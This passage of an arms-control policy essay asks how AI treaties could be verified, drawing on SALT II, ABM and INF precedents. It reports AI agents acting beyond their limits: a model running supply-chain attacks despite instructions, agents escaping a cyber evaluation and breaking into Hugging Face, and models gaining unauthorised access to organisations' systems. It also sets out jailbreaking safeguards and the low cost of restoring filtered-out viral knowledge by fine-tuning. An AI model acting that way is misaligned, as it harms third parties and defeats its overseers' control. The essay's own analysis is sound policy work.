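The safeguards do visibly affect Fable's behaviour in some ways. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a general programming benchmark because the cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. But customers can easily misinterpret such effects. In July, many users of the earlier Fable 5 were convinced that Anthropic had made the model itself worse. By paddo's account, an outside benchmarking firm then found that the weights were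 the same and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

The difference between Fable and Mythos is a poor marker by the four-question test. Customers can see it, but only because Anthropic lets them. The model's underlying ability doesn't depend on the safeguards. Anthropic could remove them by changing its own software, without any visible change to the data centre. The difference also doesn't hold for a whole type, because a developer can vary it between customers. OpenAI, for example, has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users the company flags as high-risk.

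Under a type rule like SALT II's, Fable would count as capped if Mythos did. This would be consistent, since the two have the same weights, but it would cap a product on general sale because of what a few vetted customers can do with those weights. A treaty that exempted Fable would have to rely on the developer to keep the safeguards on.

Developers have made safeguards harder for customers to get around. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in December 2025 that it could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its testers needed several hours, up from minutes, to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that defeats a model's safety rules generally, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Anthropic considers its current safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible,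 to defeat. Such safeguards are useful against criminals, but a state that owns a model does not have to defeat its own filters.

### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

Developers treat AISI as a trusted tester, so it can ask for a model without filters. AISI has said that it switches off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that look for hacking, to measure what a model can do without them.

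Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it in a simulation and watched for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and the still older GPT-5.5 never did.

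These percentages compare different models, not one model with and without its filters, so they do not measure how much Astra's filters normally hold back. AISI was also studying whether the models would attack targets outside their instructions, so a model that could attack but followed its instructions would have scored zero. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The test does show that the weights OpenAI was about to sell could already carry out such an attack without retraining.

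### Adding tools and running time

An owner can also change a model's *scaffolding*, the software around its weights, without changing the weights. Scaffolding might let the model search documents, run programs, keep notes or divide a job among several copies of itself.

Sometimes the owner only has to let the model run for longer. AISI tested several models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The models got further as AISI let them read and write more text, up to 100 million tokens. A model that fails an inspector's test with a low token limit may therefore pass with a higher one. A treaty that limited what a model can do would have to specify how long the model may try and which tools it may use, and the owner could ignore both limits as soon as the inspector left.

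### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that never learned about biological weapons should be harder to convert than one that knows about them but refuses to discuss them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed 8 to 9% of all documents, including some harmless ones.

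The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, but no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

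Filtering produces a difference closer to the one SALT II required of the Myasishchev tankers than the difference between Fable and Mythos. Fable is like a bomber with a locked bomb bay, whereas a filtered model is more like an aircraft that never had a bomb bay.

The method had two weaknesses. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool, so an owner could make up for some of the missing knowledge without changing the weights. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

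Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the owner already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model. By the formula in the European guidelines, the original training took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, roughly one part in 1,800. The MIRI draft treaty permits up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models, nearly 8,000 times what this conversion would need.

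### Did Evo 2 regain what its developers left out?

Filtering training data is an especially common safeguard for biology models. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, which it processes as long strings of letters. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect *eukaryotes*, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Anyone can download Evo 2, so anyone with the right data can train it further.

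According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, researchers partially restored the ability Evo 2 lacked because of filtering by fine-tuning it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. GovAI concludes that this kind of filtering slows people down but does not stop them.

The developers' filter may not have removed everything. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced *BioRiskEval*, a set of tests that also covers models of this kind. The researchers found that harmful knowledge may persist inside a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it, as Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* explains. One of these techniques, probing, leaves the weights unchanged, so a treaty that prohibited only further training would not cover it.

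Some of the ability returned, but it is hard to say how much of the loss was recovered. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. They avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein models, which ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed data, and almost all of the lost performance came back. For the largest model, which was the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. A server with eight such chips could do it in an afternoon. It would use about 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what an American home uses in a day and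 too little for a satellite to detect.

An inspector who tested only the permitted work would also notice little, because the conversion only slightly worsened the models' performance on non-viral proteins. The loss was less than a tenth of the gap that the conversion closed on viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models predicted features of proteins, which falls short of showing that they could cause harm. They also trained only one copy of each model, and all the models came from a single family. But most specialised biology models have no filter to undo. Epoch AI found that 95% of frontier language models had some kind of safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other biological models it counted.

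### How lasting removal could become

The most encouraging results of 2026 suggest that filtering becomes more durable as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that undoing the filter on a model with 3 billion parameters took at least 30 times as much computing as on a model one-twentieth the size. They think the computing needed could plausibly become a substantial obstacle to undoing it on much larger models.

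Their survey of related work includes a method that Roland and colleagues (2026) developed and tested on language models of up to 5 billion parameters. During training, the method concentrates the unwanted knowledge in a small part of the network, which the developer can cut out before release. Here too, larger models lost more ability. The method can produce both versions from one training run, so a developer could give the complete model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else.

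Unlike Fable and Mythos, those two versions would have different weights, and the reduced one really would be less capable. This might be a serious barrier for a member of the public who downloaded it. But the owner would still have the complete version, or could keep the part it removed, and restoring the ability would take no longer than copying a file.

The rising cost of fine-tuning also matters less to a state than to a criminal. If a model 300 times larger than the biggest protein model cost 3,000 times as much to convert, the bill would be about $240,000, which is unlikely to deter a defence ministry. This is only an illustration, since nobody has tested filtering at that size. Finding the data may be harder than paying for the chips, though viral sequences are mostly public, and an army could retrain a crop-counting model on photographs of its own tanks.

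If fine-tuning failed, the owner would have to retrain the model with the missing material included. At the chip prices that Maiwald and colleagues assume, retraining the model from *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $75,000. Retraining DeepSeek's V3 would cost about $11 million. The markers in chips and electricity are not much use below that scale.

A state may also be able to avoid retraining by starting from another developer's model. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that downloads one can convert it on its own computers, where the original developer cannot monitor it.

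### A testing rule for AI

An AI treaty could copy the ABM Treaty's ban on tests "in an ABM mode" by prohibiting the parties from training or evaluating permitted models on capped tasks.

Such a rule would need a definition, as the original did. Suppose the capped task is breaking into defended computer networks. Following the American criteria of 1972, a permitted model might count as tested "in a capped mode" if its owner did any of these things:

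- trained it on records of break-ins, or on exercises that imitate them;
- ran it against a real defended network or a realistic copy of one;
- ran it alongside a capped system during a test of that system;
- gave it tools or running time that made no sense for its permitted work.

(The list is illustrative, and no government has proposed it.)

Everything on this list could take place inside one building, unlike a missile test. AISI's hardest hacking test, *Zero Energy*, shows how little there might be to see. It is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. A model starts without login details and must gain control of the research department's systems. In December 2026, AISI announced that two general-purpose OpenAI models had done this with their safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).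 GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra took about 43 hours and $429.

AISI ran the whole test without internet access, so outsiders know about it only because AISI chose to publish the results. A few other tests have come to light by accident. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's internal cyber evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A treaty can hardly rely on accidents like this for evidence.

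### Can a capped ability appear without special training?

Even if the parties could observe every test, the rule would work only if a model needed practice at a capped task to become good at it. That assumption was reasonable for missile defence but looks doubtful for hacking.

In its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, AISI suggested that gains in hacking may follow from general gains in reasoning and autonomy, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 71.4% of AISI's hardest set of hacking tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 68.6%. Such similar scores for general models from two competing companies are consistent with AISI's suggestion, but they don't prove it, because both companies may have trained their models on hacking exercises.

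The results on Zero Energy support the same conclusion. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt and in all 12 of its runs. Whatever OpenAI had trained it on, the model did not need practice on this network, so the test revealed an ability it already had. If a testing rule had prevented AISI from running the test, the model would have been just as capable, but fewer people would have known.

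The assumption holds up better in biology. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not pick up the missing knowledge from the rest of their training. The protein models also seemed to need examples from a particular family of viruses to predict that family's proteins well. This may be because biology depends more on specific facts, which a developer can leave out, whereas hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

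Even in biology, permitted training can restore some of a capped ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins only, training it to predict the effects of mutations. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. A rule against training on capped material would have allowed this fine-tuning.

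### Would an army rely on an untested model?

Defenders of a testing rule could reply that succeeding in one simulation is very different from being dependable in a war. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's view that a real attacker would also have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace the defenders.

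An army would therefore want trials, and a state that obeyed the rule would have less confidence in its model. How much this matters depends on the mission. A missile defence has to work nearly every time, but an intelligence agency that tries to enter fifty networks may be satisfied with three. Each failed attempt uses little computing, though it may alert the victim.

The agency can also hold its trials in private, on its own computers. It can build a copy of the network it wants to enter, add human defenders and run the model against them many times. It would have to guess some details of the real network, so it still could not be fully confident. A testing rule is more promising for models that control weapons, because at least some of the trials would involve flight or explosions, which are harder to hide.

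### The rule would also stop safety tests

A ban on evaluating permitted models for capped abilities would cover most of what AISI does, as well as the work of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By September 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year testing OpenAI's models on cyber, chemical and biological tasks, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

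Companies use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 extra cyber safeguards because the model performed strongly in cyber evaluations. Without those evaluations, Anthropic might have put the same weights on general sale with weaker filters. The filters also depend on capped material, because Anthropic trained them on examples of forbidden conversations and simulated attempts to get past them.

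Several tests have done harm, which is some reason to run fewer of them but a better reason to isolate them. The attack on Hugging Face is one example. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during evaluations, and AISI reported that agents in one of its own routine tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. But if the tests were banned, the same models would reach customers with their dangerous abilities unmeasured.

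A treaty could make an exception for safety evaluations, much as the ABM Treaty's parties allowed air-defence radars to operate for air safety during tests. But a safety evaluation and a military trial can be the same test. If a model breaks into a defended network in all 12 attempts, a safety team will want stronger safeguards, and a general who reads the result will have more reason to trust the model in a war. The exception would therefore give a state's armed forces much of the evidence the rule was supposed to deny them, unless someone outside the state ran the tests and kept the results.

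## Making hidden differences visible through inspection

If someone outside the state has to run the tests, the state has to let them in. SALT II did not provide for such access. It allowed cooperative measures, such as displaying an aircraft, only to help the other side verify a difference that its own sensors could observe, so a government could not offer a tour of a tanker in place of a changed fuselage. Most of the useful differences between AI systems are invisible from outside, so cooperation would have to replace the visible feature rather than help others see it.

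The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which they agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

### X-rays at a missile factory

The treaty banned the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one warhead and could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union assembled both at Votkinsk, a closed city. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that the canister might hide an SS-20.

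The treaty let 30 American inspectors live beside the factory. According to *Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter in the US On-Site Inspection Agency's history, they patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and monitored every road vehicle and railcar that left. If a railcar held a missile above a certain length, the Americans could have it pulled through an X-ray machine called CargoScan. The machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, the part that fires after the first burns out.

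Two dimensions were enough because, as with the missile types in SALT II, the Soviet Union could hardly change them without building a different missile. The dimensions were a good marker by the four-question test from the bomber treaties, except that they were not visible until the X-ray machine revealed them. The measurement also disclosed little, since the Americans did not need to know how the missile steered or what its fuel contained.

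But an X-ray machine can record more than two numbers. In February 1990, soon after the Americans finished installing CargoScan, Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of its magnetic tapes, the operating procedures and radiation safety. The concern about tapes is understandable, because experts could later study a stored image for details unrelated to the treaty.

On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviet side refused to let it go through CargoScan. The Americans watched it constantly for eight days. Soviet officials then took it away and sent out two more without imaging, though they opened the first missile's canister when the American commander asked. They evidently objected more to the machine than to the Americans learning which missile it was. James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart, and the Los Angeles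 Times (1990) described his protest as probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. Experts from both countries spent five days at the factory and agreed on new procedures. CargoScan was working by the end of March, almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived.

The two governments had foreseen this kind of problem. Their *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989, let a host refuse any inspection equipment that could "perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements". If the inspectors could not persuade their escorts to allow an item, it went back on the aeroplane or into locked storage.

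Imaging did not become standard practice. Under START I, American monitors at Votkinsk could still measure vehicles and look inside the larger ones, but they could no longer X-ray them, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

### Counting warheads from outside

The Soviet Union also converted some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, where the missiles had their warheads on. Inspectors there used the neutron measurements that Fujimoto and Benz contrasted with AI verification. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, from the same agency's history, describes the procedure:

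1. In the summer of 1989, a special team measured the neutrons coming from known SS-20s and known SS-25s, while Soviet escorts confirmed the readings.
2. At a converted base, inspectors measured each canister from outside and compared the result with the earlier readings.
3. If the two differed by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings showed, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

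The random check made up for weaknesses in the neutron test. A state that could fool the detector would still risk being caught at every inspection, and an honest state had to open only one canister. Both sides also recorded the data, so neither had to rely on the other's readings.

An inspector of AI systems could copy the random check but would have no equivalent of the neutron measurements or the monitoring at the factory gate. A model's weights can leave a building over a network cable, and making another copy costs almost nothing.

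### A fingerprint for a model

Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) was an early attempt to design inspections for AI systems, mainly for machines such as military drones. One suggestion was to record inspected software as a hash, a short code that exposes any change to the original without revealing its contents. A common hashing method turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes would compute the same kind of code.

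A hash could serve as a fingerprint for an AI model. Inspectors would test the model, a trusted device would hash its weights, and the inspectors would take the hash home. Later, another device would hash the weights in use. If the hashes matched, the inspectors would know the model was the one they had tested, without learning anything about its weights. Mittelsteadt proposed a device that hashes a system's software from time to time and broadcasts the result, so inspectors would not have to keep coming back.

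Fingerprints are a good defence against secret fine-tuning, because even a conversion that takes very few resources changes the weights and therefore the hash. But an innocent update also changes the hash, and inspectors cannot tell from the hash which of the two occurred. So developers who update their models often would need frequent inspections.

A matching fingerprint, or hash, of the weights shows only that the model is the same one inspectors examined. If they missed a dangerous ability, the model still has it. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share their weights and would have the same fingerprint, so inspectors enforcing a treaty that distinguished them would have to hash the safeguards as well. Giving a model better tools or a longer running time would not change the hash of its weights either. The device must also read the model that is running, not a clean copy that the owner keeps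 for inspectors.

### Inspecting part of a weapon

Mittelsteadt also suggested a way to check, without reading all of a drone's software, whether a person controls its weapons. The state would divide the drone into *verification zones*, which inspectors may examine, and *quarantine zones*, which stay secret. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI. The part that fires the weapons would be a verification zone, and inspectors would trace the commands that reach it. If a firing command could come from a quarantine zone, the drone would fail the inspection.

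A small program at the border between zones could filter messages. For example, it might let a drone's navigation system in a quarantine zone send target coordinates but not an order to fire. Inspectors could read this short program much more easily than all of the drone's software, and a hash would help them notice if anyone replaced it.

This would show that a human operator gave the order to fire but, like Gubrud and Altmann's records, it would not show how much thought the operator had given the target. Mittelsteadt concedes that current weapons are too interconnected to divide this way easily, and that opening parts of them to inspectors would create cybersecurity risks. A simpler check, looking for AI chips near the firing mechanism, could fail for small drones because ordinary processors may be powerful enough to run the AI.

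### Re-running part of a training run

A *training record* would let inspectors check a model's history. While training a model, the developer would save a copy of the weights at regular intervals, along with the program and the data in the order the model received them. The developer would give inspectors a hash of each item at the time, which would make it hard to rewrite the record later. Inspectors would then choose a segment, start from the saved weights, repeat the training with the recorded data and see whether they reached the next saved copy. (They would have to tolerate small differences, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time.)

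Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and inspectors re-run 60 of them, chosen at random. If the developer falsified 50 segments, the inspectors have about a 96% chance of catching at least one. For a training run like DeepSeek-V3's, the check would occupy the original 2,048 chips for about three and a half days. But if the developer falsified only one segment, the chance falls to 6%. One segment could be enough to convert a model, since all the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* would fit in one.

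A training record would also let inspectors check how varied the training data was and how much compute the training used, both markers of generality, instead of taking the developer's word.

But the record does not show what the model learned. Maiwald and colleagues restored part of a protein model's missing ability by training it on permitted data, and a perfect record of that training would have contained nothing forbidden. The record also would not cover what the owner did after training ended. Anyone with a copy of the final weights could fine-tune the model elsewhere without changing the official record.

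### Hardware that reports on its own work

Inspectors would learn more if they could tie the records to particular chips. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. As the developer's chips run, trusted hardware hashes the program, the weights and the data.
2. The other state receives the hashes, and the developer keeps everything else.
3. For a check, the developer sends the original material in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both states helped to build and secure. Neither state can read the other's data there.
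4. The neutral data centre confirms that the material matches the hashes, tests it against the treaty's rules and releases only the results.

The trusted hardware could be the AI chips themselves. Some leading chips already have *confidential computing*, which keeps data hidden while the chip works on it and lets outsiders confirm which program is running. The hardware could also be network equipment that hashes all traffic to and from the chips. (Baker, Kulp and colleagues' tamper-evident devices would record samples of this traffic.) In either case, the hardware's report, called *attestation*, shows what work the monitored chips did.

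Each option has a serious drawback. Existing chip features could be used soon, but Harack and colleagues say more research is needed on how well these features resist very sophisticated attacks. Adding new features to chips would take years and might need help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a state might suspect that a rival's chip contained a hidden function.

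Network devices can be much simpler, and the two states could make them together with older manufacturing methods. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months to design, build and deploy, but they say the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are still unclear. Both options would require inspectors to examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously, in case the owner tampered with it. Owners who were free to experiment with Nvidia's mining limiter found ways around it.

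| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays at Votkinsk | The missile in this railcar is not an SS-20 | Whether there are SS-20s elsewhere |
| Model fingerprint | This is the model that inspectors examined | Whether they missed an ability |
| Training record | This model came from this data and this much computing | What the model learned, and what happened to it afterwards |
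| Attestation | These chips did this work | What other chips did |

### How ready are these methods?

Harack and colleagues based their estimates on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that small data centres would matter as well as large ones, and that better methods might quickly reduce the computing a given ability requires. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even this work. Their estimates in 2025 included the following:

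| Kind of agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The most important forecast, the change from "no" to "yes" for data centres, seems plausible but optimistic. The mathematics of hashing is mature, but states have never run a shared data centre that holds the military secrets of rival powers. Harack and colleagues list a plan for building one as necessary research, and they make the forecast conditional on political will.

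They are less hopeful about weapons because a drone moves around, may be out of contact and contains secrets its owner will not show. This fits the difficulties with Mittelsteadt's zones. It also means inspection would help least with military AI in the field, even though weapons have some of the best physical markers.

### Proving that nothing else exists

These methods apply to systems that a state has declared to inspectors or that inspectors have found. As Harack and colleagues point out, a state can easily prove that it has an AI ability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder, since a model may fail a test even when it has the ability. Proving that a state has no secret model is harder still.

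Accounting for chips would help. Suppose inspectors know that a state owns 100,000 advanced chips and can account for the work of 95,000. Any hidden work on the known chips is then limited to the other 5,000. But 5,000 chips of the kind DeepSeek used to train V3 could repeat that training in a little over three weeks.

The calculation also fails if the state has secretly made or bought other chips. Harack and colleagues note that secret production would compete with known production for money and engineers, which limits its likely scale. That limit helps somewhat if a treaty caps large training runs, but it doesn't help against fine-tuning, which may need only one chip.

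### When inspection reveals too much

Inspection can fail for the opposite reason, because the inspectors learn too much. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard this as the main obstacle to arms control. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, develops the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to limit them.
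2. Neither will agree unless it can detect cheating.
3. If a state cannot detect cheating with its own sensors, it needs access that the other side must grant.
4. This access may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a war.
5. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access is enough to detect cheating but not enough to endanger the state that grants it.

Coe and Vaynman argue that such a level often does not exist.

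The first premise may not hold for AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a large enough lead in AI might give one country a lasting and decisive advantage. That country would have little reason to accept limits, however good the inspections were. But if leads are small and temporary, both sides might prefer an agreement.

The second premise is reasonable for a treaty that limits something valuable. The third clearly applies, because satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing.

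The fourth premise is strong for model weights. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the whole model, unlike one who measured an SS-25 missile and could not take home a working copy. A state might therefore refuse to let a rival's inspectors near the weights.

But Vaynman distinguishes information that inspectors need from information that they might collect along the way. If a treaty requires a state to reveal the location of a military base, no equipment can keep that location from inspectors. With an AI model, inspectors need to know whether it complies but do not need to keep a copy of its weights, so in principle a state can protect the weights during an inspection.

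The locations of military chips may be harder to protect than AI models. Inspectors would like to count the chips on site, but an army that depends on them will not want its rival to learn where to attack. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in movable containers, with monitoring equipment that does not reveal their location.

Military training data falls between these cases. Suppose an intelligence agency trains its tank counter on satellite photographs, which show how sharp its cameras are and which bases it watches. A program in the neutral data centre could check the photographs without showing them to anyone, so the leak is avoidable in theory. But many agencies would probably refuse to send them to a building shared with a rival, where a single security flaw could expose them all.

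Daley adds that even ordinary information about computing can be sensitive. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis and which sites do military work.

### Answering only yes or no

Some inspection methods are meant to avoid this trade-off by releasing only a yes or a no. Vaynman describes two kinds that researchers have worked on for nuclear warheads. An *information barrier* removes sensitive details from a measurement before inspectors see the result. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else, so it could show that two warheads are the same without revealing their design.

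In a standard illustration, the owner of a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical shows them to a colour-blind inspector. The inspector hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The owner then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the owner would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The inspector becomes convinced that the colours differ but never learns which ball is red.

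The neutral data centre would apply the same idea to AI. It could test a model for a capped ability and report only whether the model passed. This is a good reply to Coe and Vaynman, because it would greatly reduce what inspectors learn by accident. The INF Treaty's neutron test came fairly close to this pass-or-fail approach, since the result depended on whether a reading fell within the 50% margin.

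But each side has reason to distrust a test that the other has written. The inspecting state would like to keep its questions secret so that the other side can't train a model to pass them, while the inspected state would like to read them first to check that they aren't a cover for spying. With a secret test, the inspecting state could find out whether a military model knows about a particular submarine base and disguise the answer as a verdict on compliance. Harack and colleagues recommend research on ways to prove that a secret test does only what its author claims. Until such methods exist, the two states would have to accept some risk of either spying or rehearsed answers.

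Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal sensitive information when combined. According to Daley, a series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite pictures and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley therefore wants inspections to have *filterability*, meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers this unproven for a whole treaty against a determined government.

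### How much doubt to accept

No inspection removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much to accept. When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in early 1963, instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, not a scientific finding. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

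Paul Nitze, a former American deputy secretary of defense whom Mittelsteadt quotes, proposed a more practical standard than certainty. He considered verification good enough if it reveals any militarily significant violation in time to respond. This is a sensible test, but AI leaves little time. The United States could have demanded the destruction of a single smuggled SS-20 missile, but if inspectors discover a forbidden model after its owner has copied it, they may never find every copy. Daley therefore wants checks during training, with a quick procedure for challenging suspicious runs.

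Opponents of a treaty can also exploit the remaining doubt by insisting that inspectors rule out every imaginable form of cheating. Inspectors would then need more access, which would make the other side more afraid of spying and less willing to agree. Daley suggests that the two sides test the inspection methods together before their positions harden, measuring how much cheating the methods detect and how much information they reveal. Scientists did this for the later comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, but their work took two decades.

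Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. The US-China dialogue on AI would be an obvious place to organise them, but as of late November it included no verification.
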